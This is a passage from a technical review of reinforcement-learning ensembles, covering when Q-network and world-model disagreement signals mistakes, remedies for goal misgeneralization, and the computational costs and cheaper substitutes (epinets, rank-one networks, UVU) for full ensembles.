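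All three predictors failed on the slippery floor because they had learned the same shortcut in training. The block had moved only while the pusher touched it, and the friction had never varied, so the latest picture and the action were nearly enough to predict the next position. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble wouldn't solve the problem, because its members would still not use the evidence.

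The study has only one task and three predictors, which received about 5% of the original model's training. More training would change the absolute level of disagreement. But the fully trained original ignored the block's motion too, so short training doesn't explain the main result.

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes another way for world models to agree and be wrong. In models like those in Dreamer, a system that learns by imagining long sequences of events, the imagined sequences tended to drift towards situations common in training, even when the real environment would have led elsewhere. As the sequences became more familiar, disagreement shrank while the prediction error grew. If the familiar situations were also rewarding, the model predicted too much reward. Khan and Šiljak didn't find this drift in their models, where disagreement kept rising over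 50 steps.

Q-networks can agree and be wrong partly because a trained Q-network's output depends only on its input. If the floor of the lava board becomes slippery but the picture looks the same, all nine members output the same Q-values as before, so their vote stays the same however wrong those values have become.

### The dispute over deep ensembles

Researchers in supervised learning, where networks learn from labelled examples, hold conflicting views about what disagreement among networks measures. The debate concerns *deep ensembles*, whose members have the same design and training data but different random seeds. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that an ensemble's uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs, and later experiments confirmed this.

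Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain why the method works by splitting an estimate of epistemic uncertainty into a part due to the random seed and a part due to resampling the data. On four classification tasks, the seed contributed more. The resampling part was 11% as large as the seed part for 50,000 everyday images and 66% as large for 900 pictures of skin lesions. The uncertainty of an ordinary deep ensemble closely matched the seed part, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so varying only the seed captured most of the estimated uncertainty.

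Jain and Bates assume in their theory that the model can represent the truth and that data are plentiful, which excludes the shared errors that Jiménez and colleagues describe. Jain and Bates also suggest that a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than extra data would, but adding members doesn't help with a purple cell that none of them saw in training.

The opposing view is that a single network gives much the same information. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, also found that networks disagreed more on unfamiliar images. But when they compared familiar and unfamiliar images about which the individual networks were equally uncertain, disagreement was nearly the same. It had risen because each network had become less certain, which could have been measured with one network.

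Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network of about the same accuracy. Both improved on a single small network, largely on the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on a new test set, so disagreement seems to indicate where a larger network would do better. Mixing different architectures didn't make ensembles more robust than their accuracy on familiar images would predict.

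Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a similar result for simplified networks in which only the last layer learns. If each member has more adjustable weights than there are training examples, the average of infinitely many members equals a single infinitely wide network. The variance across members is therefore the expected squared difference between one member and that wide network. This variance matches a standard measure of uncertainty only under special assumptions about the random features.

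Larger networks tend to agree more than smaller ones, even when both have learned from the same data. In the networks that Dern and colleagues studied, the variance is roughly inversely proportional to the width, so members four times as wide would have about half the standard deviation. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) describes a related effect, in which the disagreement between whole ensembles vanishes as each ensemble grows. A threshold chosen for small Q-networks may therefore be too high for large ones.

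Both sides accept that disagreement between networks rises on unfamiliar inputs, but they differ on how much it adds to a single network's own measure of uncertainty. The case against ensembles is weaker for ordinary Q-networks than for image classifiers. A classifier outputs probabilities, so one network can express uncertainty, while a DQN outputs a single value per action with no margin of error. A fair comparison would test nine DQNs against one larger network that predicts quantiles of the reward, with the same total number of weights. Even if the ensemble did better, its networks could still share mistakes, which neither method can detect from its own outputs.

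### Remedies for false agreement

#### Varying the training environments

The most effective remedy in CoinRun was to stop always placing the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and that more variation reduced it further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of a level could find coins anywhere in it.

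A little variation isn't always enough. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, the agents kept relying on the corner until the cheese could appear in quite a large area. The designer also has to think of the right feature to vary, since varying a coin's position, for example, doesn't prepare an agent for a slippery floor.

A designer could also vary the training procedure between members, so that they have less in common than networks that differ only in their seeds. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the training procedure as the basis for predicting an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar environments. It compares agents from over 100 procedures in more than 250 such environments each. Such comparisons could help find procedures that lead to different goals, but they would not show whether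 an ensemble built from those procedures gives better warnings.

#### Training for disagreement on unlabelled states

Another approach uses situations from the new environment without their rewards. Training requires the members to fit the known rewards but discourages them from agreeing with each other in the new situations. One member might then learn that the coin earns the reward, and another that reaching the right-hand end does.

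In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this idea using ACE, a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI. After ordinary training, the agent spent 50 steps in each of 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving rewards. ACE then produced two hypotheses about the reward, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two. Another agent pursued the correct hypothesis, which a person chose by comparing two pictures. The table shows how often each agent reached the coin in 50,000 new levels.

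| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.4% |
| ACE, hypothesis chosen by a person | 71.7% |

The gain is limited, since even the best agent missed the coin in 28% of levels. That agent also trained for an extra 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward. Armstrong and colleagues worked with reward hypotheses instead of votes. They explain little about how ACE finds these hypotheses, so the result is hard to reproduce.

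If training encouraged the Q-networks to disagree, a split vote would be a useful sign that the training rewards allow more than one goal. A unanimous vote would be harder to interpret as a probability, because the amount of disagreement would depend on how strongly training encouraged it.

Randomized prior functions need no data from the new environment. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that these priors improve an ensemble's uncertainty estimates, but didn't test them on networks that had all learned the same wrong goal. The priors may help more in that case than Khan and Šiljak's argument suggests. Each prior is a fixed random network that can't learn to ignore the coin, so moving the coin changes its output. The trainable network has learned to compensate only for the coin's usual position. But the change may be too small to matter, since the coin takes up few pixels. Khan and Šiljak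 propose testing randomized priors in future work.

#### Adding a separate novelty detector

A detector that doesn't depend on the agent's features could detect a change that all the networks miss. Trinh and colleagues tried Deep SVDD, which learns to map ordinary observations close together and scores new observations by their distance from them. On raw images, it barely did better than the agent's own uncertainty, perhaps because the coin is so small. It did better on the agent's internal features, but only about as well as asking for help at random, and its requests had no apparent connection to the coin.

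Novelty detection worked better in Rotman and colleagues' video-streaming study, where it outperformed both kinds of disagreement on average. Its input was the recent connection speed, which was what had changed. A detector is therefore most useful when the designer knows which measurements are likely to reveal a problem.

In Khan and Šiljak's experiments, the best signal of a change in physics was again the difference between prediction and observation, which they call *surprise*. It doubled on the slippery floor, while disagreement fell. After a strong shove, surprise set off the alarm in 85% of runs and disagreement in 6%, with both thresholds set to give 5% false alarms. Measuring surprise requires a model that predicts observations, which a Q-network doesn't provide. Surprise can only be measured after an action, so it can't prevent the first mistake, but it can prevent later ones if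 the first isn't fatal.

None of these detectors would flag the missing penalty for hitting a cyclist if the traffic looked and behaved as it did in training. To find that mistake, someone has to watch what the agent does in familiar traffic and compare it with what they wanted.

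## What an ensemble costs and how to make it cheaper

Extra members can't correct a mistake that all of them share, so a designer should know what they cost before adding more. An ensemble has four separate costs:

- *Environment interaction* is the number of moves the agent makes during training.
- *Training computation* is the arithmetic that adjusts the weights.
- *Memory* holds the weights and the replay buffer.
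- *Decision computation* is the arithmetic needed to choose one action.

The table shows how interaction, computation and memory depend on the number of members, K. For a single DQN, F is the amount of interaction, C the training computation, D the decision computation, W the memory for the weights and B the memory for the replay buffer. For heads on a shared body, c is the fraction of a DQN's arithmetic done in the body, and w is the fraction of its weights in the body.

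| Cost | Fully separate training | Separate networks, shared experience | Heads on a shared body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction | KF | F | F |
| Training | KC | KC | [c + K(1 − c)]C |
| Memory | K(W + B) | KW + B | [w + K(1 − w)]W + B |
| Each decision | KD | KD | [c + K(1 − c)]D |

### Ten members on Atari

Osband and colleagues trained bootstrapped DQN on 200 million frames per game. Their network's body consists of three layers that process the image, and each head has a layer of 512 units followed by the Q-values. In a game with six actions, these layer sizes put about 83% of the multiplications in the body, but only 5% of the weights. With K = 10, the costs are roughly as follows:

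| Cost | One DQN | Fully separate | Shared experience | Ten heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frames played | 200 million | 2 billion | 200 million | 200 million |
| Training computation | 1 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Weights | 1.7 million | 17 million | 17 million | 16 million |
| Replay buffer | 7 GB | 70 GB | 7 GB | 7 GB |
| Multiplications per decision | 9 million | 93 million | 93 million | 24 million |

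At the normal speed of an Atari console, 60 frames per second, 200 million frames take 39 days and 2 billion take more than a year. An emulator can run much faster than the console, but a physical robot can't be sped up in this way. Sharing experience among the members avoids the extra time, although Lin and colleagues found that members trained on shared moves usually play worse individually than a DQN trained alone.

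An ensemble can even reduce how much an agent needs to interact with its environment. Bootstrapped DQN reached human scores 30% faster on average than an ordinary DQN, though its best scores were about the same.

The heads reduce the amount of arithmetic but barely reduce the number of weights. This matters little here because even 17 million weights take only about 70 MB, compared with 7 GB for a buffer of one million moves. Fully separate agents need 70 GB for buffers only if they train at the same time. If they train one after another, they can reuse the same 7 GB, and no agent needs the buffer after training.

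### Why ten members don't take ten times as long

Osband and colleagues reported in 2016 that ten heads increased the running time by less than 20% on the same machine, which they did not name. Hoel and colleagues trained their highway agent on a desktop computer in 2020. Training for five million steps took 36 hours for a single DQN and 72 hours for ten separate networks with prior functions.

In both cases, the members shared their experience, so the game or traffic simulation ran only once per move. Hoel and colleagues also updated the ten networks in parallel. If each member adds the same amount of time to a fixed base, their two figures imply a base of 32 hours plus 4 hours per member. Twenty members would then take 112 hours, or longer if the computer had no capacity left for parallel work.

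The ten heads on Atari need 2.5 times the arithmetic of one DQN but take only 20% longer to run. This is probably because a small network leaves much of a graphics processor idle, so the processor can calculate the extra heads in almost no extra time. That advantage shrinks with larger networks. It also depends on every head learning from every move, because training needs about twice as many updates if each head learns from only half of the moves.

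Training the networks in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation. Ten desktop computers could train ten separate highway DQNs in 36 hours, but they would use 360 machine-hours, five times as many as Hoel and colleagues' ensemble needed.

On a processor that performs ten billion multiplications per second, running ten Atari networks would take about a hundredth of a second, which is fast enough for a truck that needs one decision per second. Much larger networks might need to run in parallel to finish in time.

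#### Shared targets can cost more

Averaging the members' estimates to form a shared target can make training computation grow faster than the number of networks, K. *Reducing Variance in Temporal-Difference Value Estimation via Ensemble of Deep Networks* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes MeanQ, an algorithm in which every member draws its own batch from the replay buffer. All K networks must then evaluate the next states in all K batches, which takes K² evaluations per round, or 100 with ten members. If each member computes its own targets, ten evaluations are enough. Separate targets therefore need less computation in this design, and they are also better for measuring uncertainty.

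### How many members to train

A few members are often enough for good play. In Osband and colleagues' test on the game Breakout, more heads sped up learning, but a few heads provided most of the benefit. On their chain of states, small ensembles also explored successfully, though larger ones were more reliable.

Measuring confidence can require more members than choosing an action. Once a large majority favours one action, further votes rarely change the choice, but they do improve the estimate of the minority's size, which is imprecise in a small ensemble. A small ensemble also gives the designer few possible thresholds. With five members, a single dissenting vote lowers the vote share from 100% to 80%, while with twenty it lowers it to 95%.

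*Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zanger, 2026) reports how ensemble size affects both accuracy and uncertainty estimates, though for image classifiers rather than Q-networks. The ensembles learned to classify small pictures, such as digits or clothing, and Zanger then used their uncertainty to detect pictures from other data sets. Going from three members to fifteen raised accuracy only from 96.9% to 97.2%, which is 9% fewer errors. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar pictures rose from 0.923 to 0.940, which closed 22% of the gap to a perfect score.

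Ten members are a reasonable starting point, and both Osband et al. and Hoel et al. used ten. To find a better number for a particular task, a designer can train twenty members on a small version of the task and test random groups of five, ten and fifteen of them. The smallest group that predicts mistakes about as well as all twenty is large enough. If the members share experience, this test may be slightly misleading, because all twenty helped collect the data.

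#### Fewer but more varied members

An ensemble also needs fewer members if they differ more from one another. Zanger combined two types of network that generalize differently to unfamiliar states. Both predict the distribution of total future reward, but one predicts the probability of each total in a fixed list, and the other predicts quantiles.

Zanger tested this ensemble on three versions of a first-person maze in which the agent had to find an object. The ensemble was the only method to succeed in all ten runs of every version, and it used far fewer networks than the other ensembles.

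These were tests of exploration. The design has a drawback for measuring confidence because the two representations approximate the same distribution in different ways, so they can still disagree somewhat after training has converged. Zanger proved an upper limit on this disagreement, and the limit shrinks as the representations become finer.

### Cheaper substitutes for a full ensemble

Several methods try to get an ensemble's uncertainty estimate without training K complete networks. Some still produce separate votes, while others produce only a measure of spread.

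| Method | What the designer trains | What it provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two quantile networks | Two complete networks | Two votes and a value spread |
| Epinet | One network and a small addition | A vote for every random draw, and a value spread |
| Rank-one network | One network and a few extra numbers per member | K votes and a value spread |
| Single-model estimates | A network that estimates uncertainty, besides the Q-network | A variance but no votes |

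#### Two quantile networks

Clements and colleagues use *anchoring* to keep their two quantile networks different. This technique adds a penalty that pulls each network's weights towards its own set of randomly drawn values.

One test of whether two networks are enough to estimate the spread used twenty anchored networks trained on samples from a fixed normal distribution. It compared the spread among all twenty with the estimate from each of the 190 possible pairs. On average, the pair estimates equaled the spread among all twenty. They were noisier, but the noise decreased as the number of quantiles rose.

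However, the method estimates only an upper limit on the uncertainty of the Q-value. The Q-value is the average of the quantiles, so if their errors are independent, they largely cancel out. With 32 quantiles, the true standard deviation of the Q-value would then be √32, or about 5.7, times smaller than the limit. If the errors all move together, the limit is exact, but the 32 comparisons contain no more information than one. The estimate can still be useful for ranking states, but if it is as precise as the calculation for independent errors suggests, it is well above the Q-value's own uncertainty.

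Using only two networks also saves less computation than it seems to. With 200 quantiles and six actions, two networks of the Atari design need about 2.1 times the arithmetic of one DQN, while ten heads on a shared body need 2.5 times. The two networks have the advantage that they share no layers.

#### The epinet

An *epinet* is a small network added to an ordinary one. Osband and several colleagues introduced it in 2021. Applied to a Q-network, it works as follows:

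1. The large network processes the state once and outputs a Q-value for each action.
2. The program draws a random list of numbers, called an *epistemic index*.
3. The epinet receives this index and the large network's internal features, and outputs a correction to each Q-value. Part of the epinet is a fixed random network that plays the same role as a prior function.
4. The action with the highest corrected Q-value gets one vote. The program then repeats steps 2 and 3 with a new index.

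Training fits the corrected values to the data for every index, so the votes should agree in familiar states and may differ elsewhere. A hundred votes require one pass through the large network and a hundred through the small one.

In tests of joint predictions, networks with an epinet outperformed ensembles of hundreds of networks with far less computation. Those tests didn't measure whether the votes predict an agent's mistakes. All the votes also depend on the same features, so if the large network has learned to ignore the coin in CoinRun, drawing more indices won't help.

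#### The rank-one network

Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make the members share most of their weights in every layer. MIMO stands for "multi-input multi-output". Each layer has one shared table of weights, W, and each member k has two short lists of numbers, vₖ and sₖ. The member's weight from input i to output j is

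Wᵢⱼ × vₖᵢ × sₖⱼ

Each number in the lists starts as +1 or −1 at random. A shared weight of 0.5 can therefore act as 0.5 in one member and −0.5 in another, so the members differ without any extra training. Training then adjusts both the shared table and the lists.

A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights. Ten separate copies would have 2.6 million, but the rank-one version has only 272,384, about 4% more than a single copy.

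The method doesn't save the same proportion of arithmetic, because every member's input must still pass through the shared table. The program puts copies of the input for all members into one large batch, which a graphics processor can process at once. Nguyen and colleagues found that time and memory hardly increased with the number of members, but adding members would take longer on a processor that is already fully occupied.

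They measured training time and memory use on recordings of a simulated hopping robot, using a Tesla V100 graphics processor. Their rank-one method took 17.8 seconds per thousand training steps and used 0.97 GB of memory. PBRL, a method with separate Q-networks, took 103 seconds and used 1.8 GB. Over the full three million steps, the rank-one method would take about 15 hours and PBRL about 86. Only part of the difference comes from the rank-one design. PBRL also evaluates extra actions that are missing from the data and calculates prior functions, while the rank-one method updates its policy only every second step.

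The rank-one method averaged 83.6 across 15 data sets, compared with 74.4 for PBRL and 71.2 for EDAC, which uses ten separate networks. The methods also use different training rules, so these scores don't show that the rank-one design measures uncertainty better. A fair test would compare the rank-one method with ten separate networks trained by the same rules.

In this method, adding members also changes what the networks learn, because they all train towards the lowest estimate in the ensemble. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the lowest is on average about 0.6 standard deviations below the mean with two members, 1.6 with ten and 1.9 with twenty. This shift affects every training target, so it can build up over many steps.

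On one set of recordings of a walking robot, the score was 0.2 with two members, 92.9 with five, 112.8 with ten, 23 with fifteen and 0.4 with twenty. With two members the value estimates grew to hundreds of billions, and with twenty they fell to minus two trillion. A designer who wants more members should therefore give each one its own targets, so that adding members doesn't make the training more pessimistic.

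#### Single-model estimates

Zanger's thesis also examines whether one model can estimate the variance that a large ensemble would have. It gives a theoretical basis for *random network distillation*, an existing method that uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights. The second learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on the training data, so a large error on a new input suggests that the input is unfamiliar. Zanger proved that for infinitely wide networks this error is equivalent to the variance of an ensemble.

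Random network distillation measures only how unfamiliar the current input is. An agent can make a familiar move that leads to an unfamiliar situation, and the value of that move is then uncertain too. *Universal value-function uncertainties* (UVU), which Zanger and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes this into account:

1. Create a fixed random network, g, and treat its outputs as if they were Q-values.
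2. For each recorded move, calculate the artificial reward that would make those values correct: g(s,a) − γg(s',a'), where a' is the action the agent would take next.
3. Train a second network, u, to predict the total artificial reward, in much the same way as a Q-network learns from real rewards.
4. Use the squared difference between u and g as the uncertainty.

Suppose γ = 0.9, and g outputs 0.5 for a familiar move and 0.3 for the next move. The artificial reward is 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.23. If u has learned the correct value of 0.3 for the next move, its target for the familiar move is 0.23 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.5, which matches g's output, so the uncertainty is zero.

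If the next move is missing from the data, u might output −0.1 for it. The target for the familiar move is then 0.23 − 0.09 = 0.14, and its squared difference from g is about 0.13. The familiar move counts as uncertain because the move after it is unfamiliar.

Zanger and colleagues proved that, for infinitely wide networks, the expected squared difference equals the variance of an ensemble. A single pair of outputs gives one random sample of that difference, so averaging over several heads makes the estimate more stable. In their illustration on a chain of states, the average over 128 heads showed a pattern similar to that of 128 Q-networks. In the grid world where agents could reject unfamiliar tasks, UVU performed as well as large ensembles with much less computation.

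A third method, *contextual similarity distillation*, uses the fact that a very wide network's uncertainty about an input depends on how similar the input is to the training data. With a single training example and similarities between 0 and 1, the ensemble's variance is 1 minus the squared similarity, so an input with a similarity of 0.9 has a variance of 0.19 and one with a similarity of 0.2 has a variance of 0.96. With many examples the exact calculation is impractically large, so Zanger trains one network to approximate the result.

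On the image data, this method detected unfamiliar pictures with an AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.940 for the ensemble of fifteen. Adding altered copies of the training pictures raised the method's AUROC to 0.982. But like random network distillation, the method doesn't include uncertainty about later moves.

All three methods can indicate that an input or a value is uncertain, but none can show whether separately trained networks would choose the same action. On the lava board, they could not distinguish a 9-0 vote with widely differing values from a 5-4 vote with the same variance.

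### One larger network instead

The computation used for an ensemble could instead go into one larger network or longer training. Liang and colleagues tested both alternatives on Atari games in 2022. Their ensemble, MeanQ, averaged the estimates of five networks to compute its targets and choose its actions. After 500,000 steps, it scored higher than the single-network algorithm Rainbow in 21 of 26 games, and its average score relative to human performance was 49% higher than Rainbow's.

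In some of the games, they then gave Rainbow a network as large as the whole ensemble, made of five parallel networks that were trained as one, with their outputs averaged. This produced no significant improvement. Giving the ordinary Rainbow network five times as many updates lowered its scores, and combining both changes didn't help in the one game where they tried it.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from averaging estimates with different errors. If five estimates had independent errors of the same size, averaging them would reduce the standard deviation of the error by 55%. The members of MeanQ share targets and experience, so the actual reduction is probably smaller.

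This is good evidence for using computation on several members when data are scarce, but it is about scores, not confidence. The large network also consisted of five small ones side by side, and a single wider or deeper network might have done better. For image classifiers, Abe and colleagues found that one wider network gave much of the benefit of an ensemble.

Zanger's 2026 results suggest dividing the computation differently. On the image data, contextual similarity distillation was slightly less accurate than the fifteen-member ensemble (96.3% against 97.2%) but better at detecting unfamiliar pictures. A designer with enough computation for ten DQNs might therefore train one Q-network that needs eight times the computation of a DQN, and use the rest for UVU. None of these studies compared such a combination with the votes of ten DQNs. A useful comparison would give both the same total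 computation and test how well each predicts mistakes on the same reserved boards.
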